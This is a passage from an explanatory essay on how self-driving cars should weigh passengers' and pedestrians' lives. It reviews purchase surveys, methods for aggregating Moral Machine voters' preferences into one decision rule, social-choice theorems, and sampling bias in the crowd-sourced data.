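| Someone equally likely to be in the car or on foot | 1 in 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Commuter who seldom walks | 9 in 10 | 90% | 10% |

Anyone who would be the passenger more than half the time is safer if all cars protect their passengers first. A mandatory rule that minimises deaths is therefore not in everybody's interest, at least if we count only each person's own survival. But a commuter may have children who walk to school, and their safety would change her calculation.

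The moral case for the rule is still strong, because one person dies instead of ten. The rule also protects people such as the child, who has no knob and can't respond to a selfish driver by being selfish too. But supporters could not promise the commuter that the rule would make her safer, so they would have to ask her to accept it because it is fair.

### Which cars people say they would buy

The six American surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015 suggest that most owners wouldn't choose an unselfish setting. The dispute would matter less if they did. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, with 451 people, varied the number of lives at stake. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval grew with the number saved.

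The third survey asked 259 people how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car they would buy.

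The last two surveys asked about regulation. On average, the 376 people in the fifth survey leaned against a law requiring such sacrifices, even when each would save ten lives. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a mandatory rule could put people off self-driving cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

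A rough calculation shows how easily that could happen. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 90 of every 100 road deaths, and a mandatory rule would prevent half of the remaining ten. That is a generous assumption, because crash dilemmas are rare. If the rule made just over 5% of drivers keep their old cars, the extra deaths would cancel out the lives it saved. But the respondents were volunteers paid 25 cents to imagine a product they could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such attitudes might not last.

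Later surveys have found the same conflict, though it is sometimes much milder. Morita and Managi, in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, analysed 14,829 answers from people in Japan who had at least some intention to buy a self-driving car. On average, they leaned towards seeing the sacrifice of the passenger as the more moral choice, with a score of 59.4 out of 100. Their average likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the car that minimises deaths and 41.9 for the car that protects its passenger, a far smaller gap than in the American survey. About 37% preferred the protective car, 32% preferred the one that minimises deaths, and the rest rated them equally.

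Morita and Managi also found that people who expected self-driving cars to prevent more accidents were more likely to call the sacrifice moral, but were also more inclined to buy the protective car. If that holds elsewhere, making the cars safer will not remove the conflict.

In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui asked 460 people in China which cars they would design and which they would buy. About 56% would design a car that sacrifices a few people to save many, and 44% would buy one. More than half also refused to buy an openly egoistic car. The most popular option was a hybrid that puts the passenger first in any conflict with pedestrians and minimises deaths only when the choice is between pedestrians. Some 84% would design this car and 77% would buy it.

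This hybrid is the Ethical Knob set to its egoistic position. When the passenger's life is at stake, it acts the same way as the egoistic car that most people rejected. The hybrid may have been more popular because of how it was described, or because people liked the added concern for pedestrians. Everyone also saw it last, after three less popular designs, which may have helped.

### Do the answers change when people imagine being outside the car?

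Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, suspected that earlier surveys had encouraged selfish answers by asking people to imagine themselves only as the passenger. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. People told they were the passenger put about £10,000 less on the swerving car than on the other. People told they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £30,000 more on the swerving car. A repeat with another 300 people found the same pattern.

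The experiment shows that the framing matters a great deal, but it is harder to say whether it made people less selfish. Martin and colleagues meant the two roles to be equally likely, in which case self-interest favours neither car. But a participant could easily have assumed that she was equally likely to be any of the 11 people, which would also make the swerving car much safer for her. A real buyer also knows that she will be riding in the car she buys.

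*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, by Mayer, Bell and Buchner, reports four experiments in which what people wanted the car to do depended strongly on the role they imagined. Passengers tended to favour passengers and pedestrians to favour pedestrians, although both became more willing to minimise deaths as more lives were at stake. So a vote among car owners could produce a different rule from a vote among pedestrians, even if everybody answered honestly.

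People may also be more willing to take a small risk for others than to accept certain death for them. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users by sliding it left or right. Moving it closer to one side made a collision there more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle of the lane was the safest position overall, including for the people in the self-driving car.

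On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people and towards the one with fewer. They did much the same when they imagined being in the self-driving car, even though doing so slightly raised their own risk. They also gave a cyclist a little more room than a car carrying one person. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict between morality and self-interest may lessen when the risks are small.

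That would be good news for everyday driving, where most risks are small, but the study is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants said where the car should drive but not which car they would buy, and people in the American surveys also gave unselfish answers to moral questions. Also, only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants passed both comprehension checks, so the final group may have been less representative of Germany than the original sample.

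### Could a car have no ethics setting?

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He would build cars without any rule for choosing one human life over another. In his view, an owner who selects the egoistic mode uses the people her car kills merely as a means to her own survival. He thinks a mandatory rule lets the state use whoever is in the smaller group in the same way, and takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual. A German government ethics commission also objected to sacrificing one person to save several.

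Bracanović adds an argument for people who care mainly about consequences. Most utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, would oppose letting hospitals kill a healthy visitor to save five dying patients with his organs, partly because everyone would become afraid of hospitals. He thinks cars programmed to sacrifice people would spread the same kind of fear. He accepts that a mandatory rule would save more lives than having no setting, but does not think the difference justifies the moral damage.

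The prediction about fear is doubtful. Cars already kill people who happen to be in the wrong place, and most of us still cross the road. Bracanović considers this reply and says his point is about how similar the cases are, not how people would actually feel. But his argument depends on harmful side effects, so it is weak if people wouldn't actually be afraid. His objection to using people as means doesn't depend on side effects, and it remains a serious reason not to let a car aim at one person to save others.

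A car with no ethics setting would still distribute risk. The car in the German study has to drive somewhere between its neighbours, and if it keeps to the middle, five people on one side get no more room than one person on the other. On the narrow road, any way of dealing with the cyclist delays or endangers somebody. Even if engineers forbid the car to compare lives in a crash, they still have to decide how close it passes to other people.

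### What is left to the owner

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, argues for a compromise in which the state requires certain default settings and users have limited power to change them. Most people keep whatever default they are given, so an impartial default would probably apply in most cars. But the owners who most want to protect themselves are also the most likely to change it, so a pedestrian's safety would depend heavily on how much those owners were allowed to change.

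The arguments on both sides support stopping owners from turning the knob above 0.5, but an owner riding alone should be free to turn it lower and accept more risk than the rule requires. This respects the driver who would rather die than hit a child, and the extra risk is her own. She has a weaker claim to do this with four passengers who have not agreed, because a fully altruistic car would kill all five of them to save one pedestrian.

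Turning the knob above 0.5 moves risk onto people who had no part in the decision. The necessity defence gives some support for letting owners modestly favour themselves, but excusing a driver who panicked is different from selling her the same choice in advance. If lawmakers allow any such preference, they should set one maximum for everyone, and pedestrians and cyclists should have a say in what it is.

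Outside crash dilemmas, the owner can decide much more. She can choose how gently the car brakes when nobody is close behind, and how much of her own time to give up for other people. On the narrow road, she could tell her car to wait behind the cyclist for as long as it takes, or to leave more room than the rule requires, but she could not tell it to squeeze past.

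## How are many people's choices turned into one rule?

If pedestrians, cyclists and passengers are all to have a say in what cars do, their views must be combined. Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that does this for crash dilemmas, using answers from the Moral Machine website. It learns a preference vector for each visitor, then averages the vectors into a single summary model that represents them all. The researchers meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid harm and the law does not settle what it should do.

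### From answers to a decision

The system starts with pairwise comparisons from the Moral Machine. Each session showed a visitor 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed and one of two groups had to die. The system describes each outcome by 23 features. Twenty count the victims of each type, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The other three are the total number of victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

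Next, a program learns a preference vector, β, for each voter. An outcome *x* has a mean utility of β·*x*, the same weighted sum that scored the ways of passing the cyclist. People do not always answer the same question in the same way, so the model adds some random variation to each utility. The chance that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then:

probability of preferring *x* to *z* = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

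Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 3 gives 99.9%. The program looks for the vector β that makes the voter's answers most probable. If she spared two pedestrians instead of one passenger, a vector that gave this answer a 90% chance fits that answer better than one that gave it 60%. To compare two vectors over all her answers, the program multiplies the probabilities that each vector gives those answers.

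The third step is to summarise. With *N* voters, the summary vector is their mean:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / *N*

The designers summarized the voters' models because they did not think a car could combine the views of millions of voters in the split second it has in an emergency. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the whole mix of rankings that the voters' models give. They had no simple formula for that, so they instead used the mean vector, which best matches the voters' average utilities.

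On the road, the car lists the outcomes it can choose between. The summary model assigns a probability to every ranking of those outcomes, and the system treats these probabilities as vote shares. A ranking with a probability of 0.3 counts as if 30% of the population held it. A voting rule then uses these shares to choose one of the outcomes.

### Why the common voting rules agree

When 100 residents ranked three ways of dealing with the cyclist, waiting won under plurality and the wide gap won under the Borda count. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given one summary model of this kind, the outcome with the highest mean utility wins under all the common voting rules, though it may tie with others, so a car's designers may not have to choose between rules. The theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because some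 voters moved it up their rankings.

The proof relies on the summary model's assumption that every outcome's utility varies by the same amount around its mean. So if outcome A has a higher mean than outcome B, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped. B therefore has no group of supporters that would lead a reasonable rule to rank it ahead of A.

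No summary model could have produced the residents' rankings. If the wide gap had the highest mean, the ranking "wide, wait, narrow" would have to be at least as common as "wait, wide, narrow", but 25 residents gave the first ranking and 40 gave the second. Similar mismatches show that neither of the other two options could have the highest mean.

The theorem saves a lot of computing because the car only has to score each outcome with the summary vector and take the highest, instead of holding an election. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to more voting rules and to other common kinds of random variation. When voters' rankings are unrestricted, many of these rules can choose one option over another even though at least as many voters prefer the other. With a suitable summary model, they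 all choose the same best option. Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps a designer justify a car's decision, since she can appeal to the merits of every rule that would have made it.

I would give that justification less weight, because the agreement comes from the summary model. The voters may be as divided as the 100 residents, but averaging their vectors replaces them with an imaginary electorate for which the voting rules must all give the same result. The controversial choice is then how to summarise the voters, which the theorem does not cover.

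The same step also avoids a limit on voting methods that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet four modest conditions at once: handling any combination of rankings, respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options without regard to what people think of the others, and giving no one person the power to dictate the result. The system avoids this limit because a summary model can produce only certain combinations of rankings, and because averaging vectors takes into account how much voters prefer one outcome to another, which rankings leave out.

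Another of Noothigattu and colleagues' theorems concerns stability, which means that removing losing options does not change the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. The Borda count gives A 6 points and D 5, so A wins. If the car then detects that B and C are blocked, D wins by 3 points to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or D. A car's options can change as its sensors pick up more of the road, so an unstable rule could make it swerve back and forth. With the summary model, however, the Borda count is always stable. So is the Copeland rule, which picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes.

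### What the tests measured

The Moral Machine data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. The voters were volunteers, so they were not a representative sample of any population.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many answers the system needs by inventing 20 voters with known vectors, generating answers from those vectors, and having the program estimate the vectors from the answers. They then checked how often the true and estimated vectors gave the same winner among five outcomes. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. When voters judged outcomes by 20 features instead of ten, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. With ten features but 40 voters, they rose to 89.3% and 94.9%, presumably because more of the errors cancelled out.

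The real voters gave fewer answers about more features, so their individual models are probably worse than the simulated ones, although having over a million of them should help. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma, so they could test only the summarising step. On 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the summary model's choice with a Borda count that used the full voter models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

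This agreement measures how faithfully the summary reproduces the voter models, not how well those models describe the voters or whether the resulting choices are morally correct. If every voter's model undervalued pedestrians, the summary and the Borda count would undervalue them too, and could still agree perfectly.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested how well such voter models predict people's choices. They fitted a separate model to each of 200 Moral Machine users, who had made an average of 69 comparisons, and tested it on answers they had held back. The models predicted 60.1% of these answers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding squared terms or interactions between features made the predictions slightly worse. By contrast, models of people who had each made about 480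 choices between kidney patients predicted 87.8% correctly.

A typical Moral Machine voter's model is fitted to only 14 answers, so it probably predicts that voter's choices poorly. Averaging a million such models would reduce only the errors that differ from voter to voter.

### When the average overrules the majority

Averaging can also go wrong even when every voter's model is perfect. Suppose a car can stay on course and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. If the features are pedestrians killed and passengers killed, staying is (2, 0) and swerving is (0, 1). Two voters care equally about everyone, while a third cares much more about passengers.

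| | Weight per pedestrian | Weight per passenger | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Chance of preferring to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| Voter 3 | −0.5 | −4 | −1 | −4 | 0.1% |
| Averaged vector | −0.83 | −2 | −1.67 | −2 | 37% |

Two of the three voters prefer swerving, and the three voters' average probability of choosing it is about 56%. But the averaged vector gives staying the higher score, so the car kills the two pedestrians.

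The third voter gets her way because her vector is longer and so has more influence. She prefers staying by 3 points, while the others each prefer swerving by only 1. If points measure how much each voter cares, there is a good argument for letting her win. We often think a small group with a great deal at stake should prevail over a larger group that is nearly indifferent, and a simple majority vote ignores how much each person cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the averaged vector produces the highest total welfare if people's scores are comparable and everyone counts equally.

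But the program inferred the length of each voter's vector from how consistently the voter answered, not from any question about how much they cared. If we halve both of the third voter's weights, she still prefers staying, but she would choose swerving about once in 15 times instead of once in about 740. Her preference is now worth 1.5 points against the others' 2, so averaging the vectors makes the car swerve.

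Fourteen answers are too few to settle that, because even if all 14 were about this dilemma, the less consistent version of her would have a 38% chance of never giving the opposite answer.

Consistency is also a doubtful sign of conviction. Someone who clicks through the dilemmas using a simple rule, such as "always save the passengers", will be perfectly consistent and get a long vector, while someone who cares at least as much but agonises between two principles in each case may get a short one.

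If a voter's answers are perfectly consistent, the length of their vector may have no limit. Once a vector explains all of the answers, doubling it makes them even more probable, so the program can keep doubling it forever. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*, noticed this while adding privacy protection to the system, and capped the length of every voter's vector. The problem could be widespread in the Moral Machine data, because a model with 23 weights can usually fit 14 answers perfectly. The vector's length would then depend on the designer's cap or on when the software stopped searching.

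Another result from Wojtowicz and colleagues' test suggests that the lengths are unreliable. Besides counting correct predictions, they measured log loss, which heavily penalises a model for being confident and wrong. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. The Moral Machine models averaged 1.01, which is worse, even though they picked the right answer more often than chance. They must have been far too confident, which in a model of this kind means that the vector is too long.

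I therefore think designers should not treat vector length as strength of feeling without separate evidence. They could ask people directly how much a choice matters to them, or repeat some questions to measure consistency on its own.

### Other ways to combine the voters

The next table applies five methods to the three voters.

| Method | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average the vectors | Staying −1.67, swerving −2 | Stay |
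| Make all vectors equally long, then average | Staying −1.03, swerving −0.80 | Swerve |
| Take the median of each weight | Staying −2, swerving −1 | Swerve |
| Average the choice probabilities | 56% for swerving | Swerve |
| Vote on the case | 2 to 1 for swerving | Swerve |

Scaling every voter's vector of weights to the same length stops a consistent voter from dominating, but it gives more influence to someone who answered at random, whose short vector would otherwise have counted for little. The result also depends on the units, because measuring a risk in different units changes the size of its weight and therefore how much the scaling shrinks the other weights.

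Medians limit the pull of extreme voters. The third voter could raise her weight on passengers from 4 to 4,000 without changing the median. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention a recent method that takes the median of separately fitted models, partly to discourage strategic reporting. But taking the median of each weight separately can produce a rule that nobody wants. Suppose waiting two minutes behind a cyclist would spare the cyclist, the passenger and an oncoming driver one unit of risk each. Three voters each subtract 1 point per minute of delay and 3 points per unit of risk to one of these people, but each voter counts a different person and ignores the risks to the other two. All three would wait, because waiting loses 2 points for delay but avoids losing 3 for risk. But the median weight on each risk is zero, so a car that used the medians would overtake.

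Averaging the vectors avoids this because it gives each risk a weight of 1, so the car waits. More generally, if every voter's model scores one outcome above another, the average does too, which is an advantage of the four-step system.

Voting on each case removes the influence of vector length. Each voter's model picks the outcome it scores highest, and each pick counts once. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such voting respects unanimous preferences and gives people no reason to misstate their own. Speed is a weaker objection to voting than it was in 2017. Scoring an outcome with 1.3 million vectors of 23 weights takes about 30 million multiplications, which the computer in a modern self-driving car can do in a small fraction of a second. Polling a random 10,000 of the models would be even faster and would usually come within one percentage point of the full result.

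The designers would still have to decide how to count a model's uncertain predictions. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) points out that if each prediction counts as a whole vote, a change in a voter's predicted probability has no effect until it crosses 50%, when it moves the whole vote. Suppose two voters each have a 51% chance of preferring to swerve and a third has a 1% chance. Swerving wins 2 to 1 if votes are counted, but its average probability is only 34%. Averaging seems better when the models are as uncertain as those for the Moral Machine, although it brings back some of the influence of consistent voters.

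With more than two options, majority voting may produce no clear winner. If one voter ranks three manoeuvres A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count instead gives each option points for its place in each ranking and adds them up, though this sometimes ends in a tie, as it does here. Some systems predict people's votes and then count them. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for voting rules that would probably give the same result on predicted votes as on true ones, despite prediction errors. The Borda count met this test, but it was failed by every rule that always follows pairwise majorities when they don't form a cycle.

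*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) simulated groups choosing between projects. A group that badly misjudges a project can distort an ordinary average with an extreme value, but the Borda count caps the points anyone can give. When the errors were smaller, though, the Borda count sometimes performed worst of all the methods, because it ignores how much better one project is than another.

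Researchers measure the welfare lost without that information as distortion, which is the best possible total welfare divided by the welfare that a voting rule delivers in the worst case. According to *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025), the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from rankings alone grows with the square of the number of options. Going from two options to ten could therefore multiply the worst case by about 25.

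Distortion is less of a problem if people sometimes waver. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that voters choose more consistently when they see a bigger difference between two options. The distortion of both the Borda count and the Copeland rule then has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of options, though the limit rises as people's choices become more decisive. Wavering helps because it reveals which choices people hardly care about. The four-step system relies on the same assumption to infer strength of feeling from consistency, and the assumption fails for the same voters, such as the one who clicks through with a simple rule.

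A stranger alternative, random dictatorship, draws one voter at random for each dilemma and does what she would do, so the third voter in the example would get her way a third of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that on the Moral Machine data this would lose 41.8% of the welfare that the averaged vector achieves, compared with 15.7% on the kidney data, where people disagreed less about which features were good or bad. But they measured welfare with the fitted vectors, so the result depends on the same unreliable lengths. A car that decided by lottery would also be hard to defend to the family of anyone it killed.

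### Fitting one model to everyone's answers

A designer could skip the individual models and fit one vector to everyone's answers, without recording who gave which. This is simpler and needs fewer answers per person, and developers of AI assistants commonly use a version of it. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting model can go against a preference that every voter shares.

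A single model fitted to many people's choices can score one option below another even when everyone prefers it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how, using an example from Ge and colleagues. One group of voters values two features equally, and the other group only wants less of the first feature. With suitable group sizes and comparisons, the best-fitting single model values the first feature and ignores the second. If option A has one unit less of the first feature and two units more of the second than option B, the first group prefers A because it gains a point overall, and the second group prefers A because it has less of the first feature. The model still scores A lower than B.

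Disagreement causes the trouble. When voters disagree about a comparison, the fitting program is penalized for scoring either option much higher, which keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a limited budget. Comparisons that appear often, or that involve large differences between the options, use up most of it. A small difference that everyone agrees about may affect the fit too little to be scored correctly.

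They also show that directly limiting the length of each voter's vector can cause the same mistake, even with only one voter. The limit stops consistent voters from gaining unlimited influence, but it may also make a model contradict some of a voter's own answers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general form of Ge and colleagues' theorem, which covers a broad family of fitting formulas, including the standard one, so switching to another formula in the family would not help. A moderately more complex model would not help either, because Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width.

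Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) showed in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that pooled models can also go against majority opinion, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) adds that they can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head. I find this less worrying than overriding a unanimous preference. People can reasonably disagree about whether a bare majority should defeat a minority that cares much more, but it is hard to think of a reason for a car to do what every voter thinks is worse.

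Some failures come from the features, and these affect individual models as well as pooled ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that a model that multiplies features by weights can produce only certain rankings, and the ranking everyone wants may not be among them. Suppose the only feature is the distance between the car and a cyclist. Everyone might prefer a gap of 1.5 metres to one of 0.8 metres, which is frightening, and to one of 3 metres, which puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic. No weight on distance can put 1.5 metres first, because a positive weight favours 3 metres and a negative one favours 0.8. The designers would have to add a feature for the danger from oncoming traffic, so their choice of features limits which of the voters' preferences the model can represent.

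Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead of the fitting formula. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a pooled linear model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every kind of trade-off evenly and the two options always differ by the same amount. The Moral Machine instead built some dilemmas around a single contrast, such as men against women or old people against young ones, and filled others with random characters. A pooled model trained on the answers could give those contrasts more influence just because they appeared more often.

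## Whose choices are in the data?

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built can represent only the people who chose to visit the Moral Machine website.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the data the site collected between June 2016 and December 2017. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions, roughly 17 each. At the end of a session, visitors saw how their choices compared with everyone else's and could share the result on social networks. The researchers hoped the site would go viral, because testing so many preferences on a representative sample in every country would have been nearly impossible.

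### What the Moral Machine asked and found

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The thirteenth was completely random. Each side had one to five characters. The program also varied at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million dilemmas possible.

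Random variation in the dilemmas makes each preference fairly easy to estimate. To measure the effect of age, the researchers subtracted the share of older groups that visitors spared from the share of younger groups that they spared. Both groups were equally likely to be in the car's path, so the other factors cancel out over millions of answers. The researchers used weights to adjust for the program showing some kinds of dilemma more often than others. Visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, which gives an effect of 0.49. An effect of 0 would mean no preference, and 1 would mean that everybody always spared the younger group.

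*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column of the table converts each effect into the approximate share of choices that favored the more popular option.

| Preference | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
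| High status over low status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

An engineer could not simply copy these effects into a car as weights. Visitors had to choose one group, so the table cannot show how many would have preferred a car that ignored age or status. The sizes of the effects also depend on which dilemmas the site showed. For example, the dilemmas about age always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues expected that adding an equal number of dilemmas with similar people on both sides would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and increase those of swerving, crossing legally and being a pedestrian.

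### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A program then repeatedly merged the countries with the most similar results until three large clusters remained. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

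The preference for sparing the young and people of high status was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in all three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally. Most of these differences are in how strongly people hold a preference, rather than in which side they take.

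The clusters are rough. Some countries had barely 100 respondents, who together would have answered only about 260 dilemmas on age at the average rate. Chance could move such a country's age effect by about 0.1 in either direction, and most countries' age effects lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. For small numbers of clusters, the best merging method also depended on which of two standard measures of fit was used. The map is better evidence that moral preferences vary between regions than that any particular country belongs in its cluster.

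The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine answers differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are reliable even though the participants were volunteers. The correlation is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random. But it could also appear if every country's sample leaned towards young men to the same degree, so it doesn't show that the results are accurate for any one country.

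### Who answered

Only about a quarter of visitors to the Moral Machine site gave their personal details in an optional survey. Of those who did, about 70% were men and 28% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that most of the 463,675 respondents it describes were under 30. The site was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili.

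Awad and colleagues checked whether this skew mattered. They split the respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and found that no split reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly, so a sample with more women would have shown a stronger preference in the same direction. People who skipped the survey also made similar choices to those who completed it.

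The researchers ran their most thorough check on only one of the 130 countries, the United States. They sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and compared the size of each cell with census data. If a cell held 1% of the respondents but 3% of Americans, they counted each of its answers three times. This barely changed eight of the nine effects. The exception was the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The argument over the Ethical Knob is about that preference, so the Moral Machine is a poor guide to what the American public thinks on that question.

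### A representative survey

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a more carefully chosen group in Sweden for *Should it stay, or swerve?*. In spring 2017, while the Moral Machine was still running, they invited 2,500 members of a university's online panel, balanced by sex, age and education. The 1,317 who took part made 12,815 choices. Their average age was 49, almost exactly the Swedish average, and 54% were men.

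In their dilemma, a rock falls onto the road in front of a car. The car can hit the rock and kill its own passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing. Respondents spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were crossing on a red light and rose to 89% when they were children.

The 78% is much higher than the 55% in the Moral Machine, but the volunteers may not be the reason. The Swedish car could only kill pedestrians by swerving, so anyone who disliked swerving would also have spared the pedestrians. The Moral Machine varied separately whether the car swerved and whether it killed pedestrians. Further analysis by Habla and colleagues suggests that the swerve, or something like it, mattered a lot. The average respondent accepted a first pedestrian's death only if it saved about four passengers, but after that counted each extra passenger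 and pedestrian about equally.

The comparison is more useful for children and jaywalkers, because swerving was the same in all three versions. The Swedish respondents favoured children and penalised jaywalkers, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports the same preferences in seven American and Danish studies. They are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the young men who visited one website, although their exact strength is much less certain.

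### What reweighting can repair

Suppose 70% of the respondents to a survey are men, and that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women want cars to put passengers first. The raw result is a majority:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

To give the sexes equal influence, an analyst multiplies each man's answer by 50/70, or 0.71, and each woman's by 50/30, or 1.67. Support then falls to 50%, which is no longer a majority. The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it gives more weight to the smaller group's answers. A thousand answers weighted this way are about as informative as 840 from an evenly balanced sample.

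The correction assumes that the women who answered think like the women who didn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the survey mostly attracted women who like new technology, and only 30% of all women want passengers to come first, the true figure is 45%. The reweighted result is still 50%, and the error can't be detected from the data. Each woman's answer also counts 2.3 times as much as a man's, so anything unusual about the women who took part affects the result more than it did before reweighting.

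An analyst could also weight for interest in technology, but only if the survey had included a question about it and someone knew how common it was in the population. Correcting a sample's balance on one trait can also worsen its balance on another. The Moral Machine's female respondents tended to be young, so giving women more weight would have made the sample even younger. That is why the American check used combinations of age, sex, income and education.

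Weighting can't correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. Of the 300 American cells, 20 had no respondents. The researchers dropped these cells, which represented less than 4% of the population. They could have estimated the missing answers from similar cells, but the people in the empty cells would still not have been asked.

More data of the same kind would not help either. The standard error of the Moral Machine's age effect is tiny (0.0008), but it measures only error due to chance. In the example above, a million respondents would still give 54%.

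### Quotas and random selection

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting with quotas. For example, they can stop accepting men once they have enough and keep looking for women. This balances the sample without weights, but researchers still fill each quota with whoever is easiest to find, so the women over 70 in a sample may all be people who enjoy online surveys.

Random selection is better because it also balances traits that nobody thought to measure. If researchers draw names by chance from a list of the whole population, the sample will include people who love technology and people who hate it in roughly the same proportions as the population. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 is usually within about three percentage points of the true figure, which is more accurate than an estimate from a million volunteers that is off by four points.

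But the people selected also have to answer. Only 53% of those invited to the Swedish survey made any choices, and they had already joined a panel that answers surveys. Just 2% of them were unemployed, compared with 7% of the population. If 60% of those who answered favoured an option, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 32% to 79%, depending on what the others thought. The real error is probably far smaller, but finding out requires persuading some of those who didn't answer to take part.

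### Which population should count?

A sample can only represent a particular population, and the designers have to choose which one. Awad and colleagues suggest that their respondents may be close to the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to use self-driving cars first. If so, the data would help a company learn what its customers will accept. But being early customers is a weak reason to let these people decide how the cars treat everyone else, since they would mostly be inside the cars.

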